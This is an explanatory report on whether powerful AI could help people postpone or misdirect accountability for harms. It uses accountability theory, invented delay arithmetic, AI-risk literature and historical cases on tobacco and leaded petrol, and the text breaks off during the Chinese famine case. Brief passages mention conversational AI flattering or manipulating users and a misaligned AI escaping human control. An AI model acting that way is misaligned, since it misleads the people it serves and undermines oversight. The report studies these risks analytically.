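# Could powerful AI be used to delay or misdirect accountability, and who would want that?

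## How societies notice harm and hold someone responsible

When a factory, a medicine or a government policy injures people, the damage usually stays limited because somebody notices it, finds the cause and makes the responsible party stop and pay. This process is slow and often fails, but much of our everyday safety depends on it. One worry about capable AI is that it could help some people delay the process or direct it at the wrong culprit, so that a harm a town or country could have repaired early grows into a catastrophe. Judging that worry requires some knowledge of AI and more knowledge of how societies correct harm.

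Most of these AI systems are language models, which learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and write. Given tools and a task, they can also act as agents that search, run programs and send messages. At the end of 2026, the best of them can complete long technical projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists large software migrations, three working electronic devices, and a computer-checkable version of the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. They do worse where no program can check the answer. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had models design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses internal data from OpenAI and Google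 to argue that agents manage far shorter tasks in real work than extrapolations from benchmarks suggest.

### What accountability is

People mostly use "accountability" as a compliment. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Bovens complained that the word had come to resemble a "dustbin filled with good intentions", and proposed a narrower sense that can be checked against the facts. He defined accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which may be a court, a parliament, a regulator, the press or the electorate. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

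This definition excludes much of what is called accountability. A company that posts its emissions data on a website is transparent but not yet accountable, because although forums need such data, nobody in particular has to read it or may demand an answer. A publicity campaign is not accountability either, because it gives the audience no chance to ask questions. Scholars have disagreed about whether the definition should include consequences, and some would require only reporting, justification and debate. Bovens requires the possibility of consequences, because without it the actor is only volunteering information. The possibility is enough, so a court that acquits a defendant has still held the defendant to account. Bovens also prefers "consequences" to "sanctions", because many ombudsmen get redress for victims without being able to punish anyone.

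Accountability is harder to apply in large organisations. Many people contribute to a decision, and they have often left by the time it goes wrong, so a forum may not know whose conduct to judge. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands. A court can get round it by fining the organisation as a whole, and a parliament can do so by making the minister answer for everyone below. Actors face a matching problem of many eyes, in which several forums want different information and apply different standards. Having several forums is useful to the public, though, because an actor who has satisfied or silenced one may still have to face another.

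Bovens finds three purposes for accountability in the literature. The first is democratic control. Voters and their representatives need to learn what officials have done in their name and be able to make them change course. The second, which goes back to Locke and Montesquieu, is the constitutional purpose of preventing abuse of power. Accountability serves this purpose if courts and auditors can uncover corruption and the penalties deter it. The third is learning. Accountability should give organisations feedback on their failures and a reason to act on it, and should teach others in the same position as well. These purposes can conflict. Judges who strike down a law may check an abuse but also thwart an elected majority, and heavy anti-corruption procedures can leave an agency too rule-bound to learn anything.

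Bovens wrote about public bodies, mainly those of the European Union. A private firm has no voters, so it is subject to democratic control only through the laws that elected bodies pass and enforce. The other two purposes apply to firms with little change.

### The correction chain

*The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes* (Felstiner, Abel and Sarat, 1980) describes, from the injured person's side, the stages before an actor has to answer to a forum. Someone must first perceive an injury ("naming"), then hold somebody at fault for it ("blaming"), then ask that party for a remedy ("claiming"). One example is shipyard workers who had installed insulation for ten years and took it for granted that they would have trouble breathing. Asbestosis became a ground for compensation only when the workers began to regard their breathing as a problem. Felstiner, Abel and Sarat point out that most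 injuries never get past these early stages, so no court records them. They add that a failure to notice may be "self-induced or externally manipulated", and mention people living downwind of a nuclear test site, whose knowledge of their own cancers may depend on what those responsible for the radiation disclose.

A society corrects harm in five steps: detecting it, reporting it, attributing it to a cause, imposing consequences, and repairing the damage. This report calls these steps the correction chain. In a hypothetical case, a chemical firm's buried tank leaks solvent into the wells that supply a nearby town. A local doctor notices the same rare liver complaint in six patients within a year and writes to the health authority, which asks a laboratory to sample the wells. The laboratory finds solvent and matches its impurities to the firm's stock. Prosecutors bring a case, and a court hears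 the firm's side and fines it. The tank is removed, and the water company filters the wells until the supply is clean.

Bovens's relation applies mainly to the fourth step, where the firm must explain itself to a court. The earlier steps supply the court with its facts, and repair can happen without a court. The steps can also happen out of order. A prudent town closes its wells on the day the laboratory reports, perhaps years before a verdict. After that, a slow trial costs money and undermines justice but makes nobody else ill. The harm from a delay therefore depends heavily on which step is delayed.

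### Late, misdirected or beyond reach

Suppose the firm hears of the doctor's letter and persuades the health authority to wait for the firm's own study, and then for a review of that study. As a result, the laboratory samples the wells three years later than it would have. This is postponement, which means delaying a step in the chain. The right firm still pays in the end and the wells still get their filters, but people drink water containing solvent for three more years.

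With misdirection, the chain finishes, but the wrong party or the wrong cause is blamed. Suppose someone steers the laboratory towards a farm that once used a similar solvent, and the court fines the farmer. The case appears resolved, with a finding and a verdict, but the tank is still leaking and the town has stopped looking for the leak. Misdirection therefore tends to delay accountability too, and nobody is watching for the delay.

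People who contributed only a little to a harm can also end up with the blame. Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* argues that anger at individual AI users, such as fans' backlash over Taylor Swift's alleged use of AI in a music video, deflects responsibility from corporations and governments. If that is right, blame can be misdirected without anyone lying or planning it. It is unclear, however, whether scolding individuals reduces the pressure on companies or just happens alongside it.

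In a third version of the story, everyone knows within a week that the firm's tank is leaking, but the town still cannot do much about it. The county has closed its laboratory, the drilling records are missing, and there is no money for filters. Distrust of the health authority is so widespread that half the residents keep drinking the water after its warning. The town lacks response capacity, meaning the people, skills, records, money and trust a society needs to act on a harm it knows about. Postponement and misdirection impair the response to one harm, while a loss of capacity also slows the correction of the next one, whoever causes it.

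### What people believe and what the firm suffers

A firm that wants to escape blame for a harm can try managing perception, which means influencing what people believe about the harm and what they think others believe. It might convince residents that a virus caused the illness. It might also convince each resident that the neighbours have lost interest, so that nobody turns up to the council meeting although most of the town still blames the firm.

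Managing consequences means reducing what an actor suffers for causing harm, regardless of what people believe about it. For example, a whole town may know that a firm polluted its wells, but the firm may still exhaust the prosecutors' budget or settle cheaply with the families one at a time.

Evidence about whether AI can change opinions tells us little about whether it can help someone avoid consequences. A firm could use AI to wear out a small prosecutor's office with paperwork even if experiments showed that AI could not persuade anyone. And if AI turned out to be very persuasive, a judge with the laboratory report in hand might still impose the same fine as before. The two questions overlap when the consequence is itself a matter of opinion. Bovens gives the example of Edith Cresson, a European commissioner accused of nepotism, whose career and public image collapsed under the publicity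 created by the process of holding her to account. Someone in that position could change the consequences by changing how the public sees them.

### Hard cases

Toxicologists may disagree in good faith about whether solvent at the concentration in the wells can damage a liver, and the health authority may wait a year for better data. If the evidence really is open, nobody has postponed attribution; it takes that long. The wait may also spare an innocent farmer a fine. It becomes postponement when someone keeps the dispute going after the evidence has settled it, even if that person is a toxicologist who sincerely believes the objection. Manufactured doubt is hard to distinguish from real doubt because nobody can tell exactly when the evidence settles a question while people are still arguing about it.

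Lawful secrecy can count as delaying accountability, depending on who gets to see the secret. Suppose the firm refuses to publish the solvent's formula, as trade-secret law allows. If it gives the formula to the laboratory in confidence, it causes no delay. But if the laboratory has to spend eight months identifying the compound on its own, the secrecy has delayed attribution.

The AI industry has a real example of this kind of arrangement, though it concerned the pace of research rather than an injury to anyone. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) records that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. METR had seen that evidence and was free to state its main conclusions about risk, and to disclose that Anthropic had made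 redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Outside readers cannot check the reasoning, but they know where the gaps are, which is much better than silence. Still, METR cannot fine anyone, and if such an assessment ever uncovered a serious harm, a forum with the power to act would also need to see the redacted pages.

A sincere defence in court does not count as delaying accountability, even if the trial takes months while the firm's lawyers argue that the solvent came from an old railway yard. Bovens's definition of accountability includes explaining and justifying one's conduct, so those months are part of the process. A court that fined without a hearing would be faster but would fine the wrong people more often. A motion filed only to use up time does count as delay. The families may not see the difference, and Felstiner and colleagues treat delay that a claimant takes for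 resistance as a rejection of the claim. If the sincere lawyers win and the owner of the railway yard pays, accountability has still been misdirected, though nobody is to blame for that.

Finally, some harms cannot be known at the time. If no one suspected that the solvent hurt livers when the firm buried its tank, and no test could find it in water, then detection was impossible rather than delayed. European product law has long included a development risks defence, which frees producers from liability if they prove that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect. *Development Risks Defence in the Digital Age* (2024) reports that legislators introduced it in reaction to thalidomide, a drug that caused severe malformations in the womb. At least morally, the excuse no longer holds once a reliable test exists. A firm that deliberately avoids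 running the test is keeping itself ignorant, and is responsible for the delay from then on.

In each of these cases, the damage to the residents' livers depends on the dose and the years of exposure, whatever anyone intended, but intent does affect blame. Writing about fraud at Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, Bovens distinguishes the director who ordered secret accounts from the department head who condoned them and the statistician who merely processed data, and objects to treating them alike. The law sometimes deliberately separates compensation from blame, as in the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, under which a producer can owe compensation for a defective product without having been at fault. The directive's recitals, as published by Lexaris, describe this as the only adequate way to share the risks of modern production fairly. They also note that injured people have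 difficulty gathering evidence, increasingly so as products become more complex. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new rules into national law, according to IBF Solutions' *The new EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853*.

Knowing someone's intent also helps predict what they will do next. Someone who delays a correction on purpose will look for another way to delay it when the first is blocked, while someone who made an honest mistake tends to stop once somebody points it out.

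### Neighbouring dangers

False information is only partly related to whether harm gets noticed and corrected. Many falsehoods conceal no harm. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) begins with the January 2024 robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice and told an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters to save their vote for November. The calls were an attempt to keep people from voting and hid no earlier harm. Correction can also stall when nobody has said anything false. The same paper notes that developers can deal with a single toxic output from a model, but a million coherent submissions, each within the rules, can overwhelm the agency that has to read them.

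Seizing power goes further than delaying accountability. Whoever captures a state may permanently escape every forum that could hold them responsible, whereas a chemical firm that gains three years must still face the court afterwards. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues therefore treat the concentration of power as a separate threat, in which AI replaces people's labour and participation and so removes the leverage citizens had over those who govern them.

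The paper also distinguishes its subject from scenarios in which a misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with its makers' goals, escapes human control, and from "gradual disempowerment", the slow loss of human influence as machines take over work and decisions. Delayed or misdirected accountability requires neither, since the firm with the leaking tank could use a language model that does exactly what its users ask. But the paper does link these problems, because courts and regulators that can no longer establish who did what would be poorly placed to govern more dangerous AI systems when those arrive.

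## The argument, and what a delayed correction costs

In the town with the leaking tank, postponement meant three more years of solvent in the water. A town can recover from that. The worry about AI is that longer and cheaper delays could turn harms of this kind into harms that nobody can repair. Set out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. Societies stay safe largely by correcting harms after they appear.
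2. Until now, concealing a serious harm has been costly and leaky, and has usually worked only for a time.
3. Capable AI makes concealment cheaper and longer-lasting.
4. Some actors would gain from using AI in this way.
5. While correction waits, the harm grows, and the society's capacity to respond may shrink.

Therefore, AI could turn some repairable harms into catastrophes.

"Concealment" here includes misdirection, because a town that has fined the farmer is no longer looking for the tank. A catastrophe here is a harm that the affected society can no longer repair. Many writers on AI define the word more narrowly. Bales (2025), in *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, uses it for the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, as in extinction or a permanent dictatorship. A river basin too poisoned to clean would be a catastrophe by this report's definition but not by Bales's.

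All five premises are empirical, though they need different kinds of evidence. Premise 2 is about history, premise 3 about a technology that changes by the month, and premise 4 about incentives. Premise 5 is partly arithmetic and partly a claim about how well institutions function under strain.

Any of the five premises could be false even if the others are true. If concealment was always easy, premise 2 is false, and AI adds little to a danger people have always lived with. If hidden harms mostly stay the same size, premise 5 is false. AI might then help guilty people escape accountability for decades, which would be a serious injustice but would not lead to catastrophe. Premises 3 and 4 are harder to separate, because more people find concealment worthwhile as it gets easier. If each premise had a 70 per cent chance of being true and they were all independent, the chance that all five are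 true would be about 17 per cent.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, ask for the same discipline in arguments about extinction. The first failure, its spread, the failure of safeguards and the loss of any way to recover each need their own explanation, and evidence for one step does not establish the rest. Likewise, an experiment in which AI misled people would support premise 3 but not premise 5.

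### How much safety comes from correction

Prevention keeps people safe as well as correction, as when an inspector refuses to license a single-walled tank. But many precautions come from earlier corrections. The county requires double walls because a single-walled tank once leaked and somebody found out why. If the court had blamed the farmer for that leak, the county might have written a rule about farms instead. Misdirection can therefore lead a society to take the wrong precautions as well as blame the wrong person.

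Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people are also safer because the powerful need them. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers and customers. A ruler who lets the population sicken loses revenue and recruits even if no court or newspaper objects. Kulveit and colleagues call this implicit alignment, in contrast to the explicit alignment that comes from voting or choosing what to buy. They think people underrate implicit alignment because nobody has seen a society without it.

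Correction may also be rarer than premise 1 suggests. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) covers roughly 1,060 recorded AI incidents. In 112 of them, or 10.57 per cent, someone changed the system's design or development to address the problem and prevent it from happening again, and AI companies initiated 109 of those changes. The figure may understate correction, because a firm can fix a fault without telling anyone, and an incident can lead to compensation or a new law without any change to the product. But the paper covers only recorded incidents, and unrecorded harms are presumably corrected even less often.

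If correction is this patchy and daily life in many countries is still fairly safe, then "largely" in premise 1 is probably too strong. Most uncorrected harms must stay small, stop by themselves, or be stopped by something else. Correction matters most for harms that no rule prevented because nobody foresaw them, and that keep growing until someone intervenes. A premise limited to those harms is easier to defend and is enough for the argument.

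### The arithmetic of waiting

The following illustration uses invented numbers and does not estimate any real harm. Suppose a hidden harm does 100 units of damage in its first year, and the yearly damage then grows by 20 per cent a year. A unit might be one household's ruined well. If correction comes after *n* years, the total damage is

100 × (1.2ⁿ − 1) / 0.2

This comes to about 744 after five years and about 2,596 after ten, so doubling the delay multiplies the damage by about three and a half. If the harm had stayed at 100 a year, doubling the delay would only have doubled the damage, from 500 to 1,000.

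Suppose the society can repair 400 units a year, four times what it needs at first. The yearly damage reaches this capacity when 100 × 1.2ᵗ = 400, which gives *t* = ln 4 / ln 1.2, or about 7.6 years. If capacity also shrinks by 5 per cent a year, perhaps because chemists leave and nobody replaces them, the damage reaches it after ln 4 / ln (1.2/0.95), or about 5.9 years.

| Years of delay | Total damage so far | Yearly damage by then | Repair capacity, if steady | Repair capacity, shrinking 5% a year |
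|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 744 | 249 | 400 | 310 |
| 10 | 2,596 | 619 | 400 | 239 |
| 15 | 7,204 | 1,541 | 400 | 185 |

The crossing point matters less when someone can stop the harm at its source. Once the firm has dug out its tank, the town has only a backlog to clear. At 400 units a year, that takes a little under two years after a five-year delay and six and a half years after a ten-year delay. The cleanup is expensive, but it is still possible after the crossing point at 7.6 years. The crossing point matters for harms that spread on their own, such as an infection that each patient passes on, because finding the first case does not stop the others. Society then has to contain the harm faster than it spreads, and after the crossing point it can't, even if it understands the problem perfectly.

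The result depends heavily on how fast the damage grows, which people are unlikely to know while the harm is hidden. At 5 per cent growth, the damage would take about 28 years to overtake a steady capacity of 400. At 40 per cent, it would take about four. At 20 per cent, doubling capacity from 400 to 800 would delay that point by only 3.8 years. If capacity instead started at 400 and rose by 5 per cent a year during the delay, damage growing at 20 per cent would overtake it after 10.4 years.

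### Harms that grow and harms that stop

No real harm grows at a fixed rate forever, so the illustration applies only to some harms, and only for part of their course. It fits epidemics best, because early on each infected person infects more than one other and cases multiply. Growth ends when too few people are left to infect, but by then the disease may have spread through a whole population. Delaying the response by a few weeks at the start can therefore do far more harm than the same delay near the end.

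Damage from accumulating pollution grows differently. Suppose a factory releases the same amount each year of a substance that never breaks down, and the yearly damage depends on how much has built up. The damage is 100 in the first year, 200 in the second and 300 in the third. The total damage is 1,500 after five years and 5,500 after ten, a steeper rise than in the illustration, even though the factory never increased its emissions. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, uses greenhouse gases as a model for this kind of danger, because each emission seems minor but the total may change the climate irreversibly. If the substance does break down, the buildup eventually levels off, and so does the yearly damage.

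Entrenched power is harder to quantify. An official who escapes scrutiny for one term may get to appoint the next auditor. Bales describes a scenario in which those with the best access to AI gain power, use that power to gain more, and then use it to stay in control. Because this harm grows by reducing others' ability to correct it, delay is probably more dangerous here than in the other two cases.

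Many harms do not behave this way. A batch of faulty heaters burns fewer people each year as the heaters wear out. If it burns 100 people in the first year and the number falls by 20 per cent a year, the total never exceeds 500, even if no one ever corrects the fault. A hidden overcharge on phone bills costs the same every month, and a court can order a refund years later. Delay may be cruel in such cases, since no one can undo a child's burns, but the harm does not outgrow society's ability to respond.

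Growth also tends to expose a harm. Six hundred patients with a rare liver complaint are much harder to overlook than six. A fraud that pays old investors with new investors' money grows until it runs out of recruits, then collapses in public. Premise 5 supports the conclusion only if the harm grows while remaining hard to see or trace, as can happen with slow diseases such as asbestosis.

Some harms from AI itself might be equally hard to see. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that people who focus on vivid catastrophes and identifiable incidents can overlook harms that build up through daily use. Their case study is conversational AI, where flattery, manipulation and loss of privacy may reinforce one another. They present these as mechanisms to investigate and do not assume that repeated use is harmful. If such a harm exists, the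 correction chain would have no first case to start from, even though nobody had hidden anything.

### When the response weakens too

Bales defends in detail the other half of premise 5, that response capacity may shrink. His model of a "polycrisis" consists of three claims. AI will cause several distinct harms, such as cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and unemployment. These harms will make one another much worse. Together, they will be large enough to cause, or amount to, an existential catastrophe. Bales supports the second claim mainly by arguing that a harm that reduces response capacity, a society's general ability to cope, makes every other harm worse.

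He describes four ways this could happen. First, unemployment and inequality could produce unrest, led by people who see no way into the elite except by overthrowing it, and a state in turmoil governs badly. Second, dealing with one harm uses up resources needed for the next. Covid, for instance, took up so much of the UK's governmental, medical and scientific effort that its health systems had little spare capacity at the peaks. Third, rich people may be sheltered from the damage and so have little reason to act, like directors of the chemical firm who drink bottled water. Fourth, disinformation may leave people unable to agree on what is wrong.

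Bales's model doesn't require anyone to hide anything. Deliberate postponement would fit into it as one more harm that aggravates the others, because a society already busy with other problems would have to deal with a concealed harm late, once it had fully grown. But Bales claims only that a polycrisis is plausible enough to deserve study, and he deliberately focuses on how things could go wrong, setting aside, for example, the chance that AI makes governments more capable.

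He also mentions that a dramatic AI accident might lead to careful regulation that would reduce other harms. This is a problem for premise 5, because visible damage can build response capacity as well as exhaust it. Concealed damage can't have that benefit, so even where concealment leaves existing capacity intact, it can prevent the growth that would have followed a public disaster. For example, a town that never hears about the tank won't respond by hiring chemists or requiring double walls.

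Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) argue in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that the most worrying failures of deployed AI weaken the people and procedures within organisations that would have caught the errors. An official who has accepted a hundred sound recommendations may check the next one less carefully. Serious failures may be too rare to restore the official's caution, so trust in the system stops matching its reliability. An agency can also keep human reviewers who lack the time, evidence or authority to overrule the machine. Kasneci and Kasneci call their article a perspective piece and do not estimate how common these problems are. The 5 per cent in the illustration therefore represents a plausible mechanism and is not a measured rate.

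### Losing influence without a culprit

Kulveit and colleagues reach a conclusion as grave as Bales's without needing an accident, a crime or a cover-up. They call the process gradual disempowerment, and their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently give people roughly what they want, though nothing guarantees this.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
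3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others, as when wealth buys policy, which then produces more wealth.
6. If several systems drift together, people may lose the ability to command resources or affect outcomes, and in the end even to feed themselves.

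A government that relies on taxing wages has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated, and that reason would weaken if it could rely on taxing AI profits instead. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to "rentier states", which draw their income from sources such as oil and can more easily ignore their citizens. They add that even the cruellest systems of the past depended on people and eventually collapsed if they failed to meet basic needs, a limit that AI might remove.

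The two arguments call for different remedies. In the argument about accountability, somebody has done harm and wants to avoid answering for it, so exposure helps as long as some forum can still act. Exposure would do much less against gradual disempowerment, because every step could be lawful, public and popular. A ministry might, for example, proudly announce that it had automated its audits. Kulveit and colleagues come closest to describing deliberate evasion when they cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign to influence policy and culture as a case of one system corrupting others.

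The arguments meet where a forum tries to impose consequences. Kulveit and colleagues warn that disempowerment "may subvert our traditional mechanisms for course-correction". If firms and governments no longer need people's work, strikes would put little pressure on them, and a guilty party would have less to fear from exposure and so little reason to conceal what it did.

Kasirzadeh's account lies between these two and Bales's. In her "accumulative" hypothesis, many small disruptions wear down a society's resilience until some trigger causes an irreversible collapse. In her illustrative story, set in 2040, a cyberattack on power grids across three continents strikes a world already weakened by manipulation, surveillance and mass unemployment. Society partly recovers at times, but its capacity for self-correction keeps falling. This is premise 5 on a global scale, and the support for it is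 a thought experiment.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include only the feedback that makes matters worse. Societies also notice what is happening and fight back. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and writers have recently gone on strike for rules on AI. The illustration above has the same fault, because it includes no resistance that grows with the damage.

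This is a strong objection for harms that people can see, but a weaker one for concealed harms, because people need a target to resist. The Luddites could see the looms, but residents who blame a virus for their liver damage will not march on the chemical works that caused it. Jedlička himself remarks that when companies lay people off, the real cause matters less than whom the public holds responsible, so even fierce public anger could fall on the wrong party.

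### Reality intrudes, sometimes late

A solvent that damages livers will do so whatever anyone says about it. Many people have concluded from such facts that large deceptions cannot last. Hannah Arendt argued this in The New York Review of Books in 1971, writing about the Pentagon Papers, the US government's secret history of its decisions on Vietnam. She said a liar can get away with any number of single falsehoods but can never tell enough lies to cover all the facts, "even if he enlists the help of computers". To erase Trotsky from the history of the Russian Revolution, Stalin would have had to kill all of Trotsky's contemporaries and control every country on earth. Arendt thought totalitarian lying had terrible results, but she did not think lasting deception was one of them.

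Orwell had made a similar point in *In Front of Your Nose* in 1946. People can defend a false belief indefinitely, he wrote, until it "bumps up against solid reality, usually on a battlefield". But his examples show that this correction can come too late to help the people harmed by the error. Everyone who knew the Far East understood before the war that Britain could not hold Hong Kong, yet the government sent fresh troops there a few weeks before the Japanese attack, and they were taken prisoner. Orwell also thought that Britain nearly perished in 1940 for lack of an army that it could have had only by introducing conscription at least three years earlier.

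Arendt describes a similar case. As she read the Pentagon Papers, the intelligence services had reported the facts with astounding accuracy, and the lies were meant chiefly for the American public and Congress. She noted that the Senate Foreign Relations Committee knew none of the facts about the Tonkin incident, though the enemy knew all of them. By the time the public could read the record, the war had been going on for years. A writer in Time responds to Arendt by asking how bad reality has to get before people stop believing the myths.

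Even when reality exposes a deception, a society may no longer be able to use what it learns. Arendt describes a point at which people must act as though they trusted the lies in order to survive, and stop distinguishing truth from falsehood. Lying then no longer works, but truth that people can rely on has also disappeared from public life. In the terms of premise 5, the deception has failed, but the society has still lost its response capacity.

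The facts also have to reach people who are free to act on them. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* presents war as one of the main things that kept past societies in touch with physical facts, because rulers who feared defeat could not risk illusions about their guns. In the novel, war never ends, so it no longer has this effect. A suspicious insurer or a rival's chemist might force a chemical firm to face the facts, as a feared enemy once forced rulers to. Without somebody like that, the residents would still fall ill, but they could not learn about the tank from their illness alone.

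The objection therefore defeats the claim that AI could hide a growing harm forever, but the argument doesn't depend on that claim. In the illustration, a delay of less than eight years was long enough for a harm that fed on itself to become catastrophic. If a harm stops by itself, discovering it late is usually still soon enough to prevent a catastrophe.

### Societies that already correct badly

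A sceptic may accept all this and still doubt that AI matters much. Harms went uncorrected for decades before language models existed, and if courts and regulators are already slow, underfunded or captured, AI may not make them much worse.

The sceptic is right that only the additional delay counts. If no forum would ever have heard the residents' case, a firm that uses AI to bury it has done them no further harm. But where correction would already have come late, more delay can do more harm than the same delay would in a well-run society. In the illustration, the first five years of delay add 744 units of harm and the next five add another 1,852. If the harm has already peaked, later years of delay add less than earlier ones.

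Weak institutions also leave less time before damage exceeds the capacity to repair it. Kulveit and colleagues start by assuming that existing systems are "fairly aligned" with what people want, though they concede that the fit is far from complete. If the society in the illustration could initially repair 150 units a year rather than 400, the yearly damage would exceed its capacity after little more than two years. A firm would hardly need AI to delay correction for that long.

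The sceptic's point therefore weakens the case for blaming AI without making anyone safer. Suppose a county closes its laboratory, which delays the discovery of a leak by five years, and the firm then uses AI to delay the investigation for another five. The firm is responsible for the 1,852 units of damage in the second period, and the county is responsible for some of the 744 units in the first.

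## Past cases in which correction was suppressed or delayed

Five well-documented cases provide a rough test of premise 2, that concealment has been costly, prone to leaks and usually temporary. In the tobacco and leaded petrol cases, companies disputed published warnings. In the Chinese famine of 1959 to 1961, the Chernobyl accident and the SARS epidemic, officials kept facts from the public and often from each other.

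### Tobacco

American surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a link between smoking and lung cancer in 1939, and an article in a leading medical journal confirmed it in 1950, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. On 15 December 1953, the chief executives of all but one of the major American cigarette companies, worried by two such studies, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York. According to PBS's *A Council of War*, they formed the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, with help from the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, to keep insisting that nobody had proved smoking caused disease.

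The committee introduced itself on 4 January 1954 with "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", a full-page advertisement in more than 400 newspapers. *TIRC Announced* reproduces the text. In the advertisement, the companies concede that doctors "of professional standing" had done the experiments on mice. They say that lung cancer has many possible causes, that the authorities disagree about them, and that there is no proof that cigarettes are a cause. They promise to pay for research under a scientist of "unimpeachable integrity" and to cooperate with public health officials.

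The advertisement attacked the attribution step. It did not hide any published study, and some readers may have first heard of the mice from it. Its promise of research made waiting look responsible, much as the chemical firm did when it asked the health authority to wait for the firm's own study. Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had already reviewed the literature in 1953 and concluded that the clinical data tended to confirm the link. In 1972 a vice president of the Tobacco Institute, the industry's lobbying group, described its strategy over nearly twenty years as "creating doubt about the health charge without actually denying it".

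Little of the promised research addressed the question. The first chairman of the committee's scientific board testified in 1960 that it had run no studies of tobacco smoke. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of its grant holders said their work had anything to do with smoking and health. *Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program*, which draws on internal papers from the tobacco company Brown and Williamson, found that industry lawyers helped choose the projects and that scientific merit played little part.

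The campaign delayed the attribution of lung cancer to smoking by about a decade at most. On 11 January 1964, the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, released a report concluding that smoking causes lung cancer in men (Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society, *Blowing Smoke*). The research would have taken some of that decade anyway.

It took far longer for the tobacco companies to face consequences. Smokers began suing in 1954, and for over 40 years the industry boasted that it had never lost a case, according to *Fighting Tobacco Smoking*. Lawsuits in the 1980s forced the companies to release about 1.7 million pages of documents, which Walburn (1999), in *The Role of the Once-confidential Industry Documents*, calls the first real glimpse inside the companies. A suit that Minnesota brought in 1994 produced millions more. The federal government sued in 1999, and in 2006 Judge Gladys Kessler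 ruled that the companies had used deception to sell a product that kills, with "a single-minded focus on their financial success", as CNN (2006) reported. She ordered them to publish corrections. After years of appeals, the first ones appeared in November 2017 (*Exposure to Court-Ordered Tobacco Industry Antismoking Advertisements Among US Adults*), almost 64 years after the Frank Statement.

Tobacco killed more than 100 million people in the twentieth century, according to Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Tobacco's Toll On Global Health* (2026). Nobody knows how many of them died because of delays in addressing the harm. In January 1954, 41 per cent of Americans already told Gallup that smoking was one of the causes of lung cancer. By 1999 the figure was 92 per cent, and tens of millions of Americans still smoked. *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community* attributes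 "significant delays" in addressing the harm to the industry's disinformation, which is probably right, but it does not estimate how many people died as a result.

### Leaded petrol

Oil and car companies began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking. In October 1924, workers making the additive at Standard Oil's Bayway plant in New Jersey became violently deranged, and five of them died. Any slow harm to the public from exhaust fumes was harder to see than these injuries, but many experts warned of it at a government hearing in 1925, as Needleman and Gee recount in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. A committee of experts found no good reason for a ban and called for more study, which the government then largely left to the industry.

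Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, writes that the industry ignored the early warnings and, as profits grew, funded scientists willing to support it. The most important was Robert Kehoe, a physician who argued that people naturally carry some lead and that small amounts do no harm. His chief opponent was Clair Patterson, a geochemist who had kept finding stray lead in his samples while calculating the age of the Earth. In 1965 Patterson argued that modern people carried far more lead than their ancestors had. By then researchers could find almost no one unexposed for comparison, because about 90 per cent of American petrol contained lead between 1930 and 1976.

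The delay ended partly by luck. Car makers needed catalytic converters to meet new limits on smog, and lead ruins the platinum in them. Oxford Lead Symposium explains that the US Environmental Protection Agency also issued rules on health grounds, fearing that somebody would invent a converter that tolerated lead. The industry fought these rules all the way to the Supreme Court and lost. *Lead in petrol* (1990) reports that national surveys from 1976 onwards then showed blood-lead levels falling in close step with the use of lead in petrol. This made it hard to argue that the lead in people's blood came from somewhere else.

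Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, remarks that it took two years to put lead into petrol and sixty to get it out. Europe phased out leaded petrol between 1998 and 2005, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, used up its supply in July 2021. The Nation estimates that about 68 million young American children had toxic exposures to lead from petrol between 1927 and 1987. The UN Environment Programme estimated that ending its use worldwide prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year, according to NDTV's *Leaded Petrol Use Eradicated Globally, Will Prevent 1.2 Million Premature Deaths* (2021), though that figure depends on many assumptions about the effects of low doses.

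### The Chinese famine

In 1958 Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to collectivise farming and industrialise at speed. Local officials won praise for reporting record harvests and risked their careers if they reported ordinary ones. The government announced a grain harvest of 375 million tonnes for 1958, then later cut the figure to about 200 million. The state collected grain as if the inflated reports were true. In 1959 it took roughly 40 per cent of a poor harvest and exported more than four million tonnes.

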